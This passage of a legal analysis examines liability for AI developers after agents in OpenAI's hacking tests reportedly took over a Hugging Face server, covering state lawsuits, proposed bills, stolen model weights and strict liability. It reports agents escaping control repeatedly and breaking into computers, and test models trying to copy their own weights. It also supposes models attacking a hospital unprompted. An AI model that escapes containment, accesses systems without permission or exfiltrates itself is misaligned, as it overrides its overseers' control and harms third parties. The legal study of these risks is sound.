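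A person is reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. Recklessness fits the strongest criticism of OpenAI better than knowledge or intention does. The company knew that agents had taken over a server, and it restarted the hacking tests two days after taking that server offline. OpenAI would answer that it had not ignored the risk, because it repaired the fault before restarting the tests.

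Neither law makes a company liable merely for recklessly allowing its AI to access a computer. Congress has also barred civil suits under the federal act for negligent software design. Recklessness is worse than negligence, so the bar might not stop a claim of recklessness, but a developer would certainly invoke it.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the Senate a similar warning. He said that hacking laws could be of limited use in some of these cases because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He pointed instead to state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices.

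If Hugging Face sued under section 502 or the federal act, it would find damages easier to prove than in negligence, but OpenAI's state of mind much harder. Section 502 expressly allows a computer's owner to recover the reasonable costs of finding out whether an intruder altered anything, which a court might refuse to award in negligence. The federal act also counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, and usually requires a loss of at least $5,000. Hugging Face would probably reach that amount within a day or two of paying its outside specialists.

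### The California and Florida attorneys general

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November 2026. Unlike LASST, he has no problem with standing, because the law authorises him to sue for the public even if he has lost nothing himself. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

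Bonta also uses the Unfair Competition Law, and alleges unauthorised access to other people's systems. He further alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while its agents were repeatedly getting out. To prove deception under this law, he needs to show only that the statements were likely to mislead people, not that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

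Each of the two named defendants could face a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Penalties for the allegedly misleading statements could be much higher, because courts can count each communication to the public as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

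His other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a passable road. In 2017, a California appeals court used this doctrine to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. The companies had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta could similarly rely on OpenAI's knowledge that its models were dangerous. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports him pointing out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

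Some courts would not extend nuisance law this far. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer because it thought nuisance law was unsuited to the marketing of products. OpenAI is also likely to argue that its tests have great social value, since they show what a model can do before criminals find out. The state's answer is that the risk from unsafe tests outweighs that value, an argument that would still allow safe tests.

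Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This objection might persuade the public, but it is a weak legal defence because other developers' failures do not make OpenAI's testing safe. Those failures also support the argument that the danger was foreseeable.

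Florida has asked for a more drastic order. Its Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction, citing the attack on Hugging Face and later disclosures. It wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to National Law Review. It also wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, which has little to do with AI agents escaping human control. OpenAI could object that a Florida judge would be deciding how a San Francisco company may develop products for the whole country.

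On 12 November, several nonprofits went further still and asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a federal law to address the gap in the hacking statutes. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

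When Hawley announced the plan on 29 September, he said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. For example, if a debt-collection firm gave an agent a list of customers' passwords and told it to get the money back by any means, the firm might have deployed it recklessly even if the developer had designed it well. Hawley also said the bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

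Recklessness would be much easier to prove than knowledge of a particular break-in, because the plaintiff or prosecutor could concentrate on what the developer knew about its model before the attack. But a developer that had never thought about the risk would be negligent, not reckless, and could escape. That loophole would be serious for most products, but it matters less here because a company that runs hacking tests can hardly claim that it never thought of the danger.

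The standard would also make internal records more important. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down why they reduced a safeguard, how they planned to contain the model and who approved it, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence. But a document that described an escape as likely would be close to an admission of recklessness if the company went ahead without better containment.

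At a Senate hearing on 30 September, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans were more worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must continue to innovate, and Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly stressed competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The day before, the White House had chosen a voluntary accord with AI companies. Ohm wanted Congress to go further than the bill and adopt strict liability for AI developers. Like the two federal reporting bills, the Hawley-Murphy bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

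### Should prosecutors be able to charge the company?

Companies can already commit crimes. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected power line started a wildfire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The legal problem with AI is that, in most cases, a prosecutor needs a person whose guilty mind the law can attribute to the company.

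Manslaughter and similar offences may avoid this difficulty, because they can punish extreme carelessness about a known danger. Just Security discusses cases that suggest what juries and prosecutors treat as criminal. In the Ford Pinto case, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire killed three people. They alleged that executives had known about the flaw and accepted it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company behind the car, but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

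In the third case, Marjorie Knoller was convicted after her two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. Several people had warned Knoller, and she knew she was not strong enough to hold the dogs. A developer whose agents had escaped many times would have to worry about being compared to her. However, Knoller had received the warnings herself, while a developer's warnings may be scattered across several teams.

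Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, proposes a new offence that would not require proof of a guilty mind. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He takes the idea from a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty of an offence if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this.

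His main argument for a criminal offence is that damages only move money between two parties. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing, so no court had the chance to judge whether the tests had been safe enough for everyone else. A criminal case would not depend on the victim's commercial interests. A conviction would also publicly condemn the conduct, and a judge could put the company on probation with a supervised safety programme or order it to withdraw a model.

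Slabe prefers this to treating AIs as employees because his offence would take the company's precautions into account. Under the employee approach, a company with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none if their models committed the same act. Slabe would also require the company to prove it took care, because it has the evidence. An American court might object to that, since the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Legislatures can leave some defences for the defendant to prove, but Slabe describes his offence as negligence with the burden reversed, and defence lawyers would quote that description to argue that negligence is an element the prosecution must prove.

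Fear of prosecution could also make companies less open. LASST took much of its account of the attack from OpenAI's technical report and from an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. A company that expected criminal charges might not publish such a report or allow such an investigation. Prosecutors can partly solve this by being more lenient with companies that report their own failures, as the US Department of Justice already is for other corporate crimes. But a company would have to trust the promise of leniency when it found the failure, before its lawyers knew how serious it was.

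Another, older objection is that a company can't go to prison and its shareholders pay its fines. Slabe replies that a conviction also threatens the careers and reputations of the company's officers. He expects few convictions, and thinks the offence would be worthwhile mainly because it would make developers more careful. That is plausible for a company worried about its reputation, but no one can test it until a legislature passes such a law.

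### The hospital attack under these laws

In version A of the test case, a model attacks a hospital's network without being asked. The hospital could sue the developer under California's computer-crime law because it owns the computers. The claim's chances would depend on what the developer's staff knew and when. Suppose they got an alert at 9 p.m. that the model had entered the hospital's network, and they let it run until midnight to see what it would do. They would have knowingly allowed the access from 9 p.m. on, and the hospital would have a good claim for the damage done after that. If they first learned of the attack from the next morning's news, the claim would probably fail.

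The families of the 12 dead could not sue under section 502 for the intrusion, because the computers and data belonged to the hospital. The federal act lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss" sue, but it defines these words in terms of data, computer systems and the cost of responding to an intrusion, and was not written to compensate bereaved families.

They would have a better chance in negligence, where AB 316 would stop the developer from defending itself by saying that the model had decided to attack the hospital. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that the hospital's poor security was partly to blame. If a jury found the hospital 25 percent at fault, the hospital's $700 million claim would fall to $525 million. In California, the families could still collect all their financial losses from the developer, such as a dead parent's earnings,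 but only the developer's share of the compensation for losing a relative's company and affection.

This protection applies only if California law governs the claim. If the developer were in San Francisco but the hospital in Ohio, a court might apply Ohio law, and AB 316 might not apply. The Hawley-Murphy bill would apply in every state, but only if the developer had been reckless.

A prosecutor could consider a charge of involuntary manslaughter if the developer had ignored clear warnings that its model might endanger lives. The judge fined PG&E about $3.5 million, the maximum for its crimes. At the same rate per count, a developer convicted over the 12 deaths would pay roughly $500,000.

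## Stolen model weights and the developer's responsibility for a thief's crime

In version B of the test case, a criminal group attacks a hospital with a stolen model, and the families may be unable to get compensation from the thieves. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, published in the Texas Law Review, predicts that injured people will sue whoever has the most money, often the AI company. The families would argue that the developer guarded the weights carelessly. No American court appears to have decided a case like that, but since the 1940s courts have decided many cases about people who carelessly let a thief take something dangerous.

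### How weights leave a developer's control

An outsider might steal a model's weights by breaking into the servers that hold them, or an employee with access might copy them. *Picking AI's brain*, an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also lists bribery and extortion, malicious devices planted near the servers, searches of discarded equipment, and attacks through suppliers' software. In each case, the developer's fault, if any, is failing to prevent the theft.

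Weights can also leak without a theft, for example when an engineer copies them to an online folder, accidentally leaves it open to the public, and a stranger downloads them. Victims of a later attack would find carelessness easier to prove than after a theft, because the company's own employee exposed the file. They would still have to answer the argument that the criminal who used the model caused the harm.

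In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights. Some models tried to copy files labelled as their own weights to another server in tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, but no developer appears to have confirmed a real case. If an escaped copy attacked a hospital by itself, the lawsuit would resemble version A, with no criminal for the developer to blame, but it would resemble version B if a gang found the copy and used it.

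Some developers publish weights deliberately, as Meta did with several of its Llama models. A court would then consider whether publishing the model was reasonable given its abilities, and the developer's security would be irrelevant.

A competitor can also use distillation, which means training its own model to imitate another model's answers. It might collect those answers by sending a chatbot millions of questions through ordinary accounts. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation may breach the chatbot's terms of service, but it is not weight theft, because the original weights never leave the developer's servers and the new model has different ones. If the new model later harms someone, the victim cannot blame the harm on how the original developer stored its weights.

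The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered some imitations of frontier models. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million. The duties fell on the company that trained the imitation, provided it had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

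### Confirmed leaks and thefts

The best-known leak of model weights began in February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of large language models, for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model had already spread. Whoever shared it had probably received it legitimately and broken Meta's conditions. Training the largest LLaMA model took less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that now define a frontier model. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model.

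In the largest criminal case so far, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The case did not involve model weights, as far as public accounts show. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole thousands of pages of confidential information. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) says the documents concerned AI chip technology, which Ding took to build a start-up in China, and SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) describes the material as AI infrastructure.

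Ding stole plans for the computers that train models, which could help a competitor for years but, unlike model weights, can't be run to attack a hospital. Future victims can still use the case as evidence of foreseeability. Ding copied files for about a year at one of the world's richest technology companies, so other developers can hardly claim they never imagined an employee doing the same with weights.

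No developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since the state reporting laws do not require a developer to disclose a theft until someone is hurt.

### The developer's own claim against the thief

A developer whose weights are stolen is also a victim, and trade-secret law gives it a claim of its own. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, as long as the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model easily fit this description. The developer can ask a court to prohibit their use and award compensation, and if the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. All of this money goes to the developer, and none to the hospital or the families.

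The developer's lawsuit against the thief could help the families. To win, the developer must show that it protected the weights reasonably well, and the thief's lawyers will look for security failures. If they find that 600 employees could copy the file without anyone noticing, the families can look for the same evidence. A developer could also win against the thief and still lose to the families, because measures that are adequate for protecting a company's own business may be too weak when other people's lives depend on them.

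### Stolen cars, chemicals, explosives and guns

Van der Merwe and colleagues say a developer may owe damages for carelessly storing a model, as well as for carelessly developing or releasing one. Courts usually ask whether the thief's crime was foreseeable, but *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) finds that some courts in practice require it to have been especially foreseeable. Court decisions on this question can differ widely.

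In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver violated a traffic rule by leaving a truck unlocked in a Washington alley with the key in the ignition. Within two hours, someone drove it away and ran over the plaintiff. A federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. It reasoned that the rule existed to protect the public from people who might take an unattended vehicle, so the thief's act did not break the chain of causation.

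California's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), where a thief hit a motorcyclist with a car whose owner had left the key inside. The court held that the owner had no duty to protect strangers from a thief's bad driving. It reasoned that she could have lent the car to someone without being careless, and that leaving the key in it created less risk than lending it.

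A year later the same court decided *Richardson v. Ham*, about a bulldozer that a construction crew had left unlocked on a hilltop. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and abandoned it. It rolled downhill and through a house, injuring the people inside. This time the owners were liable, because bulldozers attract curious people, few of whom can control one, and the damage can be enormous. Stolen weights are more like the bulldozer than the car, because they are unusual and tempting, and the owner cannot stop the model once it is running on someone else's machines.

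New York's most useful case for victims is *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers with summer jobs at a school stole magnesium powder and potassium nitrate from a poorly secured storeroom and left them in some bushes. An eight-year-old boy found the chemicals, lit them and suffered burns. The school argued that the theft was an intervening cause. The state's highest court rejected this argument because theft was the danger that should have made the school lock up the chemicals. By the same reasoning, a theft of model weights can hardly excuse a developer's failure to guard them, since the main reason for guarding them is that someone might steal them.

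Courts have disagreed about whether companies are liable when thieves set off their explosives. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves in Alaska broke into a storage site and blew up the explosives they left behind to hide their crime. The state's supreme court held the companies in charge of the explosives strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings. Thieves had broken into the site before, and the court did not think it extraordinary that thieves would destroy evidence. But in *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), a man stole dynamite from a company and, about three weeks later and more than 100 miles away, used it to bomb a family's home. Indiana's Supreme Court ruled that the thief's crimes had broken the chain of causation, so the company was not liable, however badly it had stored the dynamite.

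Gun cases vary just as much. In *Valentine v. On Target* (1999), Maryland's highest court held that a gun shop owed no duty to a woman murdered with a handgun stolen from its display. Montana's Supreme Court, in *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), accepted that a man who left a pistol in an unlocked truck had a duty to store it safely. He still won, because the theft and the shooting broke the chain of causation. Massachusetts was more willing to impose liability in *Jupin v. Kask* (2006). A man with a history of violence and mental illness took a gun from a house he was free to enter and killed a police officer with it. The court let the officer's family sue the homeowner, who knew about his history and had let someone keep guns there.

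### The fertiliser-bomb lawsuits

Developers will prefer to cite two cases in which terrorists turned the defendants' ordinary products into bombs. *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) arose from the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The victims alleged that ICI had let explosive-grade ammonium nitrate reach farm shops as fertiliser. The federal appeals court held that the bombing was unforeseeable and a supervening cause, meaning it replaced anything ICI had done as the legal cause of the deaths. It reasoned that making such a bomb was so complicated that very few people could do it.

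In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing there, arguing that they could have made their products harder to detonate. Another federal appeals court rejected the claim. The court reasoned that the makers had no duty to prevent a criminal use so far from the product's purpose, and that the terrorists had both altered the materials and committed the crime.

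Both cases concerned goods that the defendants chose to sell to the public. In version B, the developer never meant the gang to have the weights, so the complaint is about its security rather than its product. The reasoning about expertise in the Oklahoma City case may also work against a developer. Few people can build a large bomb or take down a hospital network by themselves, but a capable model supplies much of the missing skill. If it lets far more people commit the crime, it is harder to call the crime unforeseeable.

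The 1993 bombing led to a second set of lawsuits that are closer to version B. Victims sued the Port Authority for leaving the centre's underground car park open to the public, although its own security advisers had warned in 1985 that someone could drive a bomb into it. In 2005 a jury put 68 percent of the fault on the Port Authority and 32 percent on the terrorists. New York's highest court threw out the result in 2011 because it considered the security decisions of the Port Authority, a public body, immune from suit. A private AI company would not have that immunity. The verdict shows that jurors may blame a careless guardian more than the criminals when it had been warned about almost exactly what happened.

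### Data breaches

Companies that lose data to hackers seem the closest comparison, since they too have lost control of a file that anyone can copy. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal details of about 62,000 employees of a medical group and used some of those details to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer had to take reasonable care of the data. The hackers' crime did not excuse the employer, because it had created the risk by collecting the data and keeping it on poorly protected computers connected to the internet.

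The employees in that case had to hand over their data, while the hospital's patients had no dealings with the AI developer. But courts are more willing to protect strangers from physical injury than from financial loss, which should help the families. Not every state takes Pennsylvania's approach. In 2019 Georgia's Supreme Court refused to recognise a general duty to protect personal information, in a case about a spreadsheet that a state agency had emailed by mistake.

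### What the families could expect

The families' chances in version B therefore depend heavily on which state's law applies. They could rely on the school chemicals case in New York and the bulldozer case in California. In Indiana or Maryland, they might lose before a jury heard how the developer had guarded the weights. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey add that a court may find a kind of harm less foreseeable if it has never happened before.

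The time between the theft and the attack could also matter, though for a different reason than with the dynamite in Indiana. Stolen weights do not wear out, but other models catch up with them. Suppose a gang steals the best model in the world and attacks the hospital three months later. Probably no freely available model could have done the same damage, so the attack depended on the theft. If the gang waits three years, anyone may be able to download an equally capable model. In that case the families could no longer prove that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths, even though it was just as careless.

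### New York's 2025 clause on intervening human actors

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act contained a rule about when a developer answers for somebody else's crime. The act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it counted as the result of the developer's activities only on these conditions:

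- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

An earlier draft, which the New York State Senate printed, required only that the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. Under that wording, even a developer with excellent security might have been responsible for a thief's crime, because having the model made the crime easier. The final wording came close to ordinary negligence law.

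The hospital attack falls below both thresholds, so the clause would not have applied to it. Suppose the gang attacks ten such hospitals, killing 120 people and causing $7 billion of damage. Even then, the attack would count only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention", since the gang used no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The clause on human actors could therefore matter in a cyberattack only if people started the model and then left it to work alone. If the gang approved every step, the attack would fall outside the definition.

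If the gang did not modify the model and could not have managed the attack with another one, the developer's storage of the weights would probably be a substantial factor. The "probable consequence" requirement is more difficult. Judges have long used the phrase "natural and probable consequence" for harm that a sensible person would have anticipated, even if it was unlikely in any given year. On that reading, a theft with a 2 percent chance each year could qualify, though nobody would call it probable in everyday English, and the developer's own public warnings about theft would count against it.

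Whether security measures could reasonably have prevented the attack would depend on how the gang got in. They could have if the gang used a stolen password that worked because the company had no second login check, but they might not have been able to if the gang exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used operating system.

The act also did not require a developer to have safeguards in place until it deployed a frontier model, and training and evaluation did not count as deployment. If a gang stole a model that had just finished training and was still being tested, the developer could argue that its duty to have safeguards had not yet begun. California's SB 1047 would have required protection before training started.

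Meeting the three conditions would not have brought the families any money. Only the Attorney General could sue, for an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The blogger Zvi, who supported the bill, pointed out in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that these fines do not grow with the size of the harm. He also noted that the state could act against inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. The clause would have mattered less in such a case, since no intervening criminal would yet have hurt anyone.

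### The comparison with carmakers

Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* argues that the bill would make developers responsible for harm they neither caused nor could control. It compares this to blaming Ford when someone drives one of its trucks to the scene of a crime. It adds that a developer would have to prove it was not responsible for later misuse of its model.

The comparison to holding Ford responsible for a burglar who drives one of its trucks is mostly wrong as an objection to the act's final text. The truck is rarely a substantial factor in the burglary, since the burglar could have taken another vehicle, and Ford has no reasonable way to stop him. Ford would therefore fail at least two of the conditions for responsibility. The act also did not make developers prove their innocence. The comparison was a stronger objection to the earlier draft, because a truck can certainly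 make a crime easier.

The comparison to a car manufacturer fits a developer that sells access to a model better than one that loses its weights. The second developer is more like a Ford test driver who leaves an experimental vehicle running outside a school with its doors open. Courts disagree about liability for stolen vehicles, but they treat the person who left the key inside differently from a car manufacturer.

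The objection is partly right, since even good security sometimes fails, but negligence law requires only reasonable care. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025), the bill's other opponents included several trade groups that objected to regulating developers before they release a model. Negligence suits avoid that problem because they come after the harm, but they leave companies less certain about what the law requires.

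### What the amended act kept

New York has since repealed the clause on intervening human actors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the entire 2025 text, including the three conditions. That text was due to take effect 90 days after the first signing, so it was in force for about a week at most. Gluck observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that California's SB 53, on which the new text is based, never had the conditions.

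The new act's clause that lets a developer blame someone else is left over from the 2025 version, which contained a nearly identical sentence alongside the three conditions. The clause does not replace those conditions, and it gives the court no test for deciding whether the developer's argument succeeds.

Victims would have a weak argument if they claimed that legislators removed the conditions to make developers more responsible for thieves, because the amendment also removed the duty the conditions belonged to. The legislature's findings help victims more. The amended act, as the New York State Senate published it, states that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That sentence creates no duty, but a lawyer could quote it to a judge who doubted that developers owed strangers any care.

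### What counts as reasonable security

Since the new act sets no test, a court would have to decide how well a reasonable developer guards its weights. The most detailed public security scale is in a 2024 report on protecting weights by RAND, a research organisation. The report describes dozens of attack methods, from simple trickery to a military takeover, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

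| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
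| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The gang in version B looks like an SL3 attacker. If it got in by a method that SL2 security would have stopped, the developer would find it very hard to defend itself in court. If the thief was instead a foreign intelligence service with a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, few juries would expect a private company to have kept it out.

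A court could also judge a developer's security against the developer's own promises. In 2025, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind promised SL5. When Anthropic strengthened its security that May, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but its policy then did not promise protection against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

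These promises matter because courts give weight to industry practice. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey list strong security for model weights among the safety procedures that developers may wish to adopt for this reason. A developer with weaker security than its competitors therefore risks liability, but one that matches them may still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugboats' owner liable even though few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time.

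Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that decision, later proposed the test from *Carroll Towing*, which compares the cost of a precaution with the average loss it would prevent. In an invented example, better security costs a developer $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft that causes harm from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If such a theft would cause $10 billion of losses, the 1.5-point reduction saves an average of $150 million a year, and a reasonable developer would pay for the security. If the loss would be $1 billion, the saving is only $15 million, and a developer could decline the security without being careless. With these numbers, the security is worth its cost if a theft would cause more than about $2.7 billion of losses.

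By this calculation, one attack on the hospital would not justify the spending. Valuing each death at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport regulators use, brings the total loss to $856 million, and better security would save less than $13 million a year. But thieves who have the weights can attack again, and so can anyone they give a copy to. If a theft would typically lead to ten attacks of this size, the saving rises to about $128 million a year. The families' lawyers would therefore want the jury to consider everything a stolen model might do, while the developer would want it to consider only the attack that happened.

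Nobody knows these probabilities, and each side would hire experts to estimate them. The families would do better to look for the cheapest precaution the developer neglected. RAND recommends some that companies can take immediately, such as reducing the number of people who may access the weights, watching for insider threats and paying outsiders to attempt a break-in. Suppose that cutting the number of employees with access from 400 to 30 costs $500,000 a year in lost time and lowers the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Even for a $1 billion loss, that reduces the expected loss by $1 million a year, twice what the precaution costs.

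The families would still have to show that the lack of that precaution contributed to the theft. The connection would be clear if the gang had bribed one of the 370 employees who did not need access. But if the gang had broken in through a flaw in the server software, the number of employees with access would probably have made no difference.

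## New York's strict liability bill

A8833, a bill in the New York State Assembly, would require the developer of a frontier model to compensate people injured by the model's own misconduct, no matter how careful the developer had been. Victims would not have to show what the developer should have done differently, as they must in a negligence claim. Unlike SB 1047 and the state reporting laws, the bill would let victims sue for themselves.

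Assemblymember Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or A8833, in June 2025. The bill is barely two pages long and applies to models above the same computing and cost thresholds as SB 1047. According to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), it went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A08833* (2025) lists no companion bill in the Senate. A8833 will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it.

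### What an injured person would have to prove

A claim under the bill would succeed if these conditions held:

- The injured person was not a user of the model and suffered a kind of harm that counts in an ordinary negligence case.
- The model caused the harm through conduct that would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it.
- Neither the model's user nor any intermediary that had modified it intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

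An intermediary might be a company that fine-tunes the model or "scaffolds" it (adds software that gives the model tools). The bill excludes defamation.

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to cut a building's energy bill. The agent switches off the ventilation in the boiler room, and fumes make a tenant seriously ill. A caretaker who did that would be negligent, and the landlord neither wanted it nor had reason to expect it. The developer would therefore have to pay, even if it had tested the model thoroughly. But if the agent had first sent the landlord its plan and he had not read it, the developer could argue that the landlord could have anticipated the result. If that argument succeeded, the tenant would have to sue the landlord or prove that the developer had been careless.

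The bill makes a developer liable however careful it was, but only if the model's conduct fell below the standard the law sets for a person. By contrast, a company that stores explosives is liable for an accidental explosion even if nobody did anything wrong. The bill is closer to an employer's liability for its employees, but it isn't limited to acts done as part of the job.

The bill might also cover some purely financial losses. New York's highest court has refused to compensate such losses on the ground that the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty. In 2001, for example, it rejected the claim of a delicatessen that had lost weeks of trade after part of a nearby office tower collapsed. On that view, losing one's savings is still "actual harm", the phrase the bill uses. A woman whom a model tricked out of her money could then claim, because a person who deceived her in the same way would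 have committed fraud. Developers would reply that legislators mentioned negligence in order to keep its usual limits.

Under the condition about what the user could have anticipated, the better known a danger becomes, the easier it is for the developer to argue that the user should have expected it. Since the attack on Hugging Face, for example, any business that gives an agent wide access to its systems has reason to know that agents sometimes break into other people's computers. A developer could strengthen this argument by listing every imaginable kind of misconduct in its terms of service. A court might decide that a general warning doesn't make a particular attack foreseeable, but the bill gives no guidance on this.

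### The presumption about the model's state of mind

For a tort that requires a state of mind, such as battery or fraud, the jury would imagine a person who had done what the model did in similar circumstances. If that person would more likely than not have had the required state of mind, the jury would have to presume that the model had it too. The developer could offer evidence against the presumption but would have the burden of persuading the jury. It could not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

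The developer could still use the facts of the case to dispute intent. Suppose an agent deletes a rival company's customer files. A person who did that would normally have known whose files they were. But if the logs show that the user had mislabelled the folder as his own, a person could have made the same mistake, and the developer could argue that the deletion was not intentional.

The developer is liable for conduct that would be a tort or a crime, but the presumption applies only to torts. This gap should rarely matter, since most crimes that injure people are also torts.

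Ayres and Balkin (2024) offer a justification for this kind of rule in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that AI agents, at least current ones, do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by giving a job to a program instead of an employee. They propose judging AI by objective standards, which compare behaviour with an external measure. The law already applies such standards to people. A driver who believes he is driving safely is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

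Ayres and Balkin call the people who design, deploy and use AI the "real parties in interest" and do not treat the program as the responsible party. A8833 reflects a similar idea, because the jury would attribute a state of mind to the model only to decide whether the developer must pay.

TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, opposed a nearly identical presumption in Rhode Island, calling it an "unworkable legal fiction" because AI systems produce outputs from statistical patterns and have no intent or purpose. Ayres and Balkin start from much the same premise but conclude that the law should stop looking for a real intention. TechNet is right that the presumption would make intentional torts much easier to prove. But without it, a claim that depended on intention could fail even if the same attack would have looked clearly deliberate had a person carried it out.

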